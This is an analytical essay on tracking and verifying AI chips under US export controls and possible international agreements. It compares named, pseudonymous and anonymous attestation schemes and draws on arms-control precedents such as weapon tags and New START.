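The United States may soon require some form of tracking for the AI chips it exports. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. That version gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026. Manufacturers would also have to report credible signs that someone had diverted their chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

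The Senate included the Act in its version of the annual defence bill. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries would work to keep it and two related measures in the final text. In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cited unnamed people familiar with the negotiations, who said that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed.

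As of 4 December 2026, Congress had not passed the defence bill, so the Act was not law. The Act has a good chance of becoming law, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Eastland describes the requirement as "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which is broader than the 2025 version. Depending on the final wording and the Commerce Department's rules, some exporters might be able to account for their chips without tracking each one's location.

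The Act is an export control, a rule that one state imposes on sales of its own technology. The US government can order manufacturers to add location checks and can decide who sees the results, and foreign buyers must accept this or go without the chips. Investigators mainly want to find chips that have reached a forbidden country and learn who sent them there. Names help because they connect a chip to its sales records. The law also requires the manufacturer to cooperate.

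An agreement between rivals would be harder to enforce, because each side would inspect the other. If China used NVIDIA's certificates to check data centres in the United States, it would have to trust that the US government had not told NVIDIA to leave some chips out of the registry or to give certificates to software that pretended to be idle chips. The United States would have the same doubts about Chinese manufacturers. Scher and Thiergart assume that any cheats would be states with the resources to attack chips in a laboratory. An agreement might also limit what chips do, for example by banning very large training runs, which the reported provisions of the Chip Security Act don't cover.

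### What an inspector has to find out

An inspector's work consists of several tasks, and most of them don't require a chip's name:

| Task | What a remote inspector needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that a chip is genuine | Neither a name nor a pseudonym | A valid signature shows that some certified chip made it |
| Count chips | A pseudonym | Otherwise one chip could answer many times |
| Detect one chip counted twice | A pseudonym that stays the same across all sites in the count | Otherwise a chip could appear at two sites under different pseudonyms |
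| Find which chips are missing | A pseudonym that lasts from one count to the next, or a name | The inspector has to compare the new list with an earlier one |
| Follow a chip's movements | A pseudonym that lasts and works at every site, or a name | The inspector has to recognise the chip when it arrives somewhere else |
| Exclude compromised keys | Neither, if someone has found the stolen key; otherwise usually a pseudonym | Verifiers can test signatures against a known key, but need to link signatures to notice an unknown one |

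An inspector can use a pseudonym to show that a particular chip has disappeared, but not to find out who bought it or where it was last seen outside the inspections. Those questions require an identifier that also appears in the manufacturer's or seller's records. To learn only how many chips are missing, the inspector needs just a reliable count and the declared number.

Physical access changes some of these answers. An inspector who can walk along the racks and see each chip respond can count them without any identifier, provided that nobody moves chips between rooms during the count. Seals and cameras can help ensure this. Scher and Thiergart argue more generally that physical access can often make up for technology that is not yet ready.

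The issuer still has to know a chip's name to keep a compromised chip from getting a new credential, but it doesn't have to share that name with the inspector.

### What tracking would reveal

Identifiers can reveal things that the inspector never asked for, such as the size of a company's fleet. Suppose that two customers each rent 1,000 GPUs at random from the same cloud provider and record the IDs in the attestation tokens. If ten IDs appear on both lists, the first customer's chips make up 1 per cent of the second customer's sample and therefore about 1 per cent of the fleet, so the provider has roughly 100,000 GPUs. This estimate would be useful to the provider's competitors and to a government trying to work out how large a model a rival could train.

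A registry that records the chain of custody would reveal more, because it would list buyers, resellers and the routes by which chips reach them. If it also recorded locations, it would map a country's data centres, including any that its armed forces use. A country might accept inspectors at a few declared sites but still refuse to give a rival such a map. A breach could expose every site at once, much as a leak from a Privacy CA could expose all its users.

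The manufacturer is another possible source of leaks. NVIDIA's attestation service receives the certificates of every chip it checks. It also stores each nonce and a hash of the chip's public key for 24 hours to block replayed answers. Customers can run the checking software themselves, but Intel, whose own attestation service offers this option, says the software still gets its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. A status request normally identifies the certificate being checked. NVIDIA allows checks at sites with no outside connection, but warns that the information about revoked chips available there may be out of date. A foreign government would have to choose between that risk and letting a US company see when its chips attest.

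Manufacturers have mostly objected on technical grounds. An industry group that includes NVIDIA said that tracking chips was untested and possibly infeasible, Eastland reports. When the Chip Security Act first came before Congress, TechRadar quoted Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored it, as saying, "I know that we have the technical tools". NVIDIA has since weakened that objection by announcing that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of chips for US government audits. But software that works for a cooperative customer may not stop a smuggler who controls the whole machine.

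Supporters of tracking can also answer some concerns about secrecy by asking for less information. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs the Act, has said that any chip leaving the United States should carry a tag "so we can tell what country it goes to". Naming a country requires much less precision than giving a street address. Scher and Thiergart see a similar advantage in remote location checks, which might reveal only a chip's general location.

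Operators could even hide their exact location by delaying their replies. A data centre 50 kilometres from the inspector's server could time its reply to arrive five milliseconds after the inspector's request. The inspector would then learn only that the data centre was within 500 kilometres, which might be enough to show that it was in the right country. However, its network address might still reveal the site. Hiding the address behind Tor would make the measurement useless, because Tor can add delays of a few seconds, which are compatible with any place on Earth.

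Belfield suggests limiting what auditors learn about a chip's work as well. Operators would send them anonymised usage reports. Auditors would also send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, an idea he takes from Shavit. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditors would learn whether the chip was in use but nothing about what it was calculating.

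## Named, pseudonymous and anonymous AI chips compared

An inspection agreement could have AI chips attest by name, under a pseudonym or anonymously. No treaty has yet used any of these methods with chips, so a comparison has to rest on how the protocols work and on what rival states have accepted for tanks and missiles.

### Four ways for a chip to answer

With a named device certificate, each chip signs using a key that leads back to a certificate from its manufacturer, as NVIDIA's chips do now. Every inspector sees the same identity at every visit.

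With a jointly run attestation CA, the chip reveals its name only to an office that both sides run. The office checks the manufacturer's certificate and certifies one fresh key for each chip in each round of inspections. Inspectors see this key but not the name. The office is a Privacy CA whose two owners distrust each other, so neither should be able to look up a chip alone. One solution is to split every record. Suppose chip number 4,812 requests a certificate. The office's computer gives one side a random number, 7,305, and gives the other side 7,507. The last four digits of their sum, 14,812, are the chip's number, but neither side can work it out from its own half. The two sides can split the office's signing key in a similar way, so that neither alone can certify chips that don't exist. They still have to trust the computer that receives the name and splits it, so both would want to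 inspect that computer.

Arms control researchers thought of such a go-between before the TPM existed. In *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, Fetter and Garwin (1989) suggested that if a state did not want its rival to recognise individual weapons by their electronic tags, a sealed device or a neutral party could stand between the tag and the inspecting side and certify that the reading was valid without revealing its details.

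If chips use DAA with a basename fixed for each inspection round, nobody has to keep a record linking names to pseudonyms. All inspectors request signatures under the same string, such as the treaty's name and the date of the round. Each chip then has the same pseudonym at every site until the round ends, and an unrelated one in the next. If chips use DAA with random bases instead, inspectors learn only that some chip with a valid credential has signed.

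### Illustration: 2,500 missing chips

Suppose an owner declares 100,000 chips, spread evenly over 50 data centres. It has secretly sold 2,500 of them, 50 from each site, and can no longer reach them. An inspector challenges every declared chip once over the network. The owner has one of its remaining 97,500 chips answer for all the missing ones.

| Design | What the inspector receives | What the inspector can conclude |
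|---|---|---|
| DAA with random bases | 100,000 valid signatures | Nothing seems to be missing |
| DAA with one basename for all sites | 97,500 different pseudonyms | 2,500 chips did not answer |
| Joint attestation CA | 97,500 different certificates | 2,500 chips did not answer, and the two sides together can look up which ones |
| Named certificates | 97,500 different names | 2,500 chips did not answer, and the inspector knows which ones |

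If all sites use one basename, a single pseudonym appears 2,501 times, which is easy to notice. A more careful owner would spread the extra answers over many chips, but the inspector would still count only 97,500 pseudonyms.

Giving each site its own basename stops inspectors from following chips between sites, but it also makes the count unreliable. The owner can have 50 chips at each site answer a second time, on behalf of the next site. Because those chips have different pseudonyms there, the inspector sees 2,000 different pseudonyms at every site and 100,000 in total, but has counted 2,500 chips twice.

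Some chips in a large fleet are always broken or switched off, so the owner can also admit that 2,500 chips did not answer and plausibly say that they are under repair. If the chips have names, the inspector can ask to see those 2,500 and will notice if the same ones are under repair next time. The inspector can't tell whether the same chips are absent each time if their pseudonyms change every round.

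Letting repaired chips answer late would deal with most of this. The inspectors would keep the round's basename in use after the main count, and each repaired chip would add a new pseudonym. The total would have to reach 100,000 by an agreed date. The owner could hand over the remains of chips that are beyond repair. Fetter and Garwin likewise wanted a procedure for returning the tag when a state destroyed a weapon.

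The designs also differ on the other inspection tasks and in what they reveal:

| | Named certificate | Joint attestation CA | DAA, one basename per round | DAA, random bases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the inspector confirm that a chip is genuine? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can the inspector follow a chip from one round to the next? | Yes | Only if both sides open the records | No | No |
| Can the inspector notice that several computers share a stolen key? | Yes | Yes | Yes, within a round | No |
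| What do the answers reveal about one chip? | Its history for as long as it is in use | The sites where it answered in that round | The sites where it answered in that round | Nothing beyond its being genuine |
| Who can match an answer to a name? | Every inspector | The two sides together | Nobody, unless someone extracts the chip's secret | Nobody, unless someone extracts the chip's secret |

An inspector with physical access to chips can identify the one behind a pseudonym. Suppose one pseudonym has answered too often, and at least one of its answers came from a site with 2,000 chips. An inspector can go there and have each chip sign under the round's basename until the suspicious pseudonym appears. This takes time, but it needs no central record and exposes only the chip the inspector was looking for. It won't work if the answers came from software using a stolen key and the original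 chip is elsewhere.

### When a missing chip can still answer

In the illustration, the owner had lost contact with the missing chips. If it has instead moved them to a secret data centre, it can forward each challenge there and send back the answer. Every chip then signs for itself, so even an inspector who knows all the names receives a complete list of 100,000. No degree of identification helps, because a chip's signature doesn't show where the chip is.

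Fetter and Garwin foresaw that a cheat could relay signals between a tag reader and a valid tag somewhere else. They thought this would be easy to prevent if an inspector had direct access to the tag. For remote checks, they proposed including coded information about place and time in the tag's response. With AI chips, the inspector could connect to the chip directly or time its reply.

DAA is awkward to time because it is slow. Casey and colleagues' TPM took about twice as long to create and certify a key as a signal in optical fibre takes to travel to the other side of the world and back. But only the last short calculation, s = r + c·f, depends on the inspector's challenge. A chip designed for the purpose could do the rest in advance and reply quickly. It could also use DAA to certify a temporary key before the test, then answer the timed challenge with that key.

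Extracted keys also defeat timing checks, because software at the declared site can answer immediately. The degree of identification matters here because it determines how many keys a cheating owner needs. With random bases, one key can answer for all 2,500 missing chips, even if extracting it destroyed the chip it came from. With names or one basename for the whole round, each missing chip needs its own key. The owner then has to extract 2,500 keys and leave every chip working, since there is little point in diverting a chip that no longer works.

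Fetter and Garwin made the same distinction for tags. Identical tags must resist even destructive attacks, because a cheat could destroy a few to learn the secret they all share, while unique tags need to resist only tampering that leaves no trace. DAA chips have different secrets, but an inspector who accepts random bases gives up most of the benefit of that difference.

### Tags on tanks and missiles

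Fetter and Garwin's main argument was that tags make a limit almost as easy to verify as a complete ban. Seeing one weapon proves a violation if a treaty bans that weapon, but not if it allows 1,000 of them. Inspectors might find 30 missiles at one site in January, 40 at another in June and 50 at a third in December, and still not know how many there were at any one time. If they issue exactly as many tags as the treaty allows weapons, any untagged weapon is illegal, and finding one is enough to prove a violation.

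Inspectors can therefore work with samples. If 1 per cent of the items are untagged, a random check has a 99 per cent chance of missing them. The chance that 300 checks all miss is

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

so 300 checks find at least one untagged item with a probability of about 95 per cent. The number of checks hardly depends on the size of the fleet. It is much the same for 100,000 chips as for ten million.

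Sampling works far less well if a cheat can copy the tags. Fetter and Garwin (1990), in *Tags*, imagined 20,000 legal tanks at 50 sites, each tank with a number painted on its side. The owner adds 10 per cent more tanks with duplicate numbers. Every week inspectors visit two sites and check a tenth of the tanks there. To prove a violation, they must find two tanks with the same number, and the chance of this is about 1.4 per cent a week and still only about 50 per cent after a year. If the tags were impossible to copy, a single site visit would expose the cheating with 98 per cent probability.

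AI chips are easier to check than tanks here, because an inspector can query all of them over a network and a computer can find every repeated pseudonym. Random visits are still necessary to check that the answers come from real chips, which the network can't show. If software produced 1 per cent of the answers, 300 random visits would probably be enough to detect it.

The rest of the tagging argument needs changes before it fits AI chips. A manufacturer gives every chip a key, whether or not a treaty allows the chip, so a valid certificate doesn't show that a chip is within the limit. The parties would have to issue their own credentials, one for each permitted chip. A permitted chip would still have its credential after being smuggled, so the rules would also have to specify where each chip may be.

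Fetter and Garwin had a similar problem with tanks that were legal in one zone but not another. Their solution was the electronic equivalent of a neutral judge with a secret list who answers yes or no to questions such as whether tank 1197 may be in zone 11. A DAA issuer could do something similar by signing the permitted site along with the chip's secret. The chip would then prove that it was allowed at that site without revealing its identity.

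Finding a single chip may also be weaker evidence of a violation than finding a single missile. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban groups of chips equivalent to more than 16 NVIDIA H100s outside monitored facilities, so finding one H100 in an office would not prove a violation. An owner could spread 2,500 H100s over 157 places without exceeding the limit at any of them, though using them together for a banned training run would still break the agreement.

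Secrecy was part of the tagging debate from the start. Fetter and Garwin wanted tags to reveal only what verification required, and they worried that a rival might trace the history of individual weapons or discover that many were not ready for use. If this was a concern, they wrote in 1990, the tag should show that a tank is an allowed tank, not "allowed tank number 13647". They imagined tags that would look identical in ordinary inspections but have hidden features that inspectors could check in a few detailed inspections. Another article from the time, *Two techniques for verifying conventional reductions*, also presented tagging as a way to exchange as little data as possible.

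### The names in New START

The United States and Russia nevertheless chose names, in the form of unique identifiers, for their nuclear missiles and bombers. The US State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers* defines a unique identifier as a production number that never repeats. The START I treaty used these identifiers only for intercontinental missiles meant for mobile launchers. New START, signed in 2010, extended them to all the intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers it covered.

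Under New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, the country that owned a weapon put the identifier on it, using its own technology, and could never change that identifier. It also had to give the other country a list of all its identifiers. If a missile was kept in a launch canister, the same identifier had to appear on the canister. Inspectors could read identifiers during visits, but only from a place their escort chose.

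According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, inspectors had only 35 Russian facilities to cover, about half as many as under START I, and the identifiers helped to track mobile missiles. New START is the best precedent for naming AI chips, because the United States and Russia told each other the identifiers of weapons that each had good reason to hide.

However, inspectors under New START read a missile's identifier much less often than a chip's would be read. An inspector had to travel to the site and stand where the escort allowed, while anyone the rules permitted might read a chip's identifier over a network every hour. New START's identifiers also did not have to resist forgery in the way that a chip's key must, because they were part of a system of visits, data exchanges and satellite observation, and a long-range missile is much harder to hide than an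 AI chip.

The choice also matters after a treaty ends. Russia stopped allowing New START inspections and exchanging the required data in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026, as Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reported. It still had no replacement six months later, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). A state that has given its rival a list of chip names can't take it back when an agreement collapses. If the rival later obtains a cloud customer's attestation records, it can still match them to the list. A list of old DAA pseudonyms would be of little use to it, because the chips would have new ones.

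### Where the comparison with PCs fails

DAA's designers wanted to protect a person whose laptop visits a bank, a newspaper and a medical forum. An AI chip in a data centre belongs to a company or a state, whose secrets mostly concern the whole fleet, such as its size, locations and customers. DAA hides which chip signed but not how many chips there are. If all the chips use one basename for the whole round, the inspector can count them exactly. Pseudonyms therefore don't protect an owner that wants to keep the size of its fleet secret, so before signing the agreement it has to decide whether to reveal that number.

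The anonymity set may also contain only one owner's chips, so even an anonymous signature reveals whose chip made it. Mixing several owners' chips would prevent this but make the count less useful. Suppose five companies declare 20,000 chips each and all the chips have credentials from the same group. If the inspector counts 97,500 pseudonyms, 2,500 chips are missing, but any of the five companies could be responsible. Inspectors will therefore want a separate group for each owner. DAA then hides only which of the owner's chips answered. This still protects the movements of individual chips, but not much else.

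Unlike a website dealing with a laptop, an inspector may be standing beside the chip. If the serial number is visible when the chip answers, the inspector can match it to the pseudonym and recognise the chip until the round ends. An inspector who reads the serial numbers again in each new round can follow the chip indefinitely. The owner could cover the numbers or, as under New START, decide where inspectors may stand. But inspectors need a close look to check for tampering, so the two sides would have to negotiate what inspectors may see.

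The likely attacker is far more capable too. A state that owns the chips can practise extracting keys from as many as it likes, with no risk that a victim will notice. One possible protection is a secure processor inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. Scher and Thiergart think one version could be ready in less than two years and then added to existing chips. Fetter and Garwin had proposed a similar protection for tags, with a membrane that would trigger self-destruction if broken.

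Finally, a PC user might reasonably trust a TPM's manufacturer, but the company that vouches for AI chips may be under a rival's laws.

DAA offers a way around this problem, because the inspecting side can be the issuer. China would issue credentials to the American chips it was going to inspect, and the United States would do the same for Chinese chips. Neither would want to certify a fake, since it would be deceiving only itself. A Privacy CA run by the inspecting side would give the chips no privacy, but a DAA issuer can't match pseudonyms to names, as long as it uses the same key for every chip in the group.

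That solution is an inference from DAA's properties, and it has two limits. The issuer learns every chip's name once, when the chip joins. The issuer also needs evidence then that each name belongs to a real chip, and this evidence is usually a certificate from the same distrusted manufacturer. Inspectors could avoid relying on the certificate by being present when the chips join.

Taking chips apart would help examiners decide whether to trust the hardware. Fetter and Garwin suggested supplying twice as many tags as necessary and letting the other side dismantle a random half. AI chips are expensive, so the sample would have to be smaller. Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, which means dismantling 300 chips would cost about $9.4 million. If 1 per cent of the chips had a hidden modification that the examiners could recognise, they would have a 95 per cent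 chance of finding at least one modified chip. They would not find out whether the manufacturer had kept copies of the private keys.

### How much an inspector should learn

Names are most useful when a count comes up short and the inspector wants to trace the missing chips. They also need no new cryptography, and New START shows that rivals can accept them. The case for names is hard to rebut for export controls.

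Under an agreement between rivals, inspectors can learn the names of individual chips when they need them without seeing the whole list. Fetter and Garwin suggested using cryptography to keep a list of tags secret while still allowing inspectors to check individual entries. An owner could do this today by hashing each line of its registry, such as "chip 4,812, site 11", together with a random number, and giving the inspector all 100,000 hashes. If the inspector picks that chip during a visit, the owner reveals the line and the random number, and the inspector checks them against the hash. The owner can't change the registry afterwards, and the inspector learns only the lines the owner opens. Opening 300 lines would reveal 0.3 per cent of the fleet.

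A joint attestation CA can also provide names on demand, and it can count chips in the meantime. It would work with chips that already have named certificates, as NVIDIA's do, so an agreement could start without waiting for new hardware. But it needs both sides to keep cooperating. If one side withdraws, as Russia did from New START's inspections, the CA can't certify keys for the next round. A side with something to hide can also refuse to open the records just when they would show which chips are missing. The parties could agree in advance that the missing chips' records will be opened automatically if the shortage exceeds some number, but then they would have to trust a machine or a third party to do it.

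DAA with one basename per round needs no such office, so there is no record linking names to pseudonyms for anyone to seize or steal. The inspector can keep counting the chips as long as they respond. This is the best of the four designs for a government that fears leaks most. But the inspector can't learn which chips are missing unless the owner also keeps a hashed registry. The chips also need code for DAA and a secret that is hard to extract. DAA's history with TPMs is another reason for caution, since chips with incompatible signatures and flawed commands remained in use for years.

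Full anonymity makes sense only if inspectors count the chips on site and use the signatures just to confirm that the hardware is genuine. Scher and colleagues think inspectors will probably need continuing physical access to check how chips are used, so their draft agreement would grant it at first. With that access, names and pseudonyms add less, and an owner could fairly ask why inspectors need them.

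*Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* (DeLand, Glaser and colleagues, 2017) revisits a similar idea from nuclear arms control, the "buddy tag". Each tag stays next to a warhead but isn't attached to it. When inspectors arrive at short notice, the owner has to show one tag for each warhead. The tags detect movement, so the owner can't bring in tags from another site after learning of the inspection. Inspectors can therefore check the number of warheads without identifying any of them.

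Challenging all anonymous chips at the same moment would not by itself give an inspector a reliable remote count, because a chip can prepare most of a DAA signature in advance. Suppose that a signature takes 0.4 seconds and every chip has to answer within 0.6 seconds. If chips could not prepare, none would have time to sign twice, and 97,500 chips could give only 97,500 answers. With preparation, the one chip in the illustration could have 2,501 signatures nearly finished before the challenge arrived. The chip's designers could forbid this, but the inspector would then have to trust that the owner had not altered the chip. Using one basename for the whole round is a simpler way to prevent a chip from being counted more than once.

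Judging from how the designs work, the choice for remote counting between rivals is therefore mainly between a joint CA and DAA with one basename per round. The joint CA is better if the parties expect to argue about missing chips, because it already has a way to recover names. DAA leaves less identifying information behind, which matters more if they expect the agreement to break down or fear that someone will steal its records. A hashed registry narrows the difference by letting a DAA system reveal selected names, but only if the owner agrees to open them.
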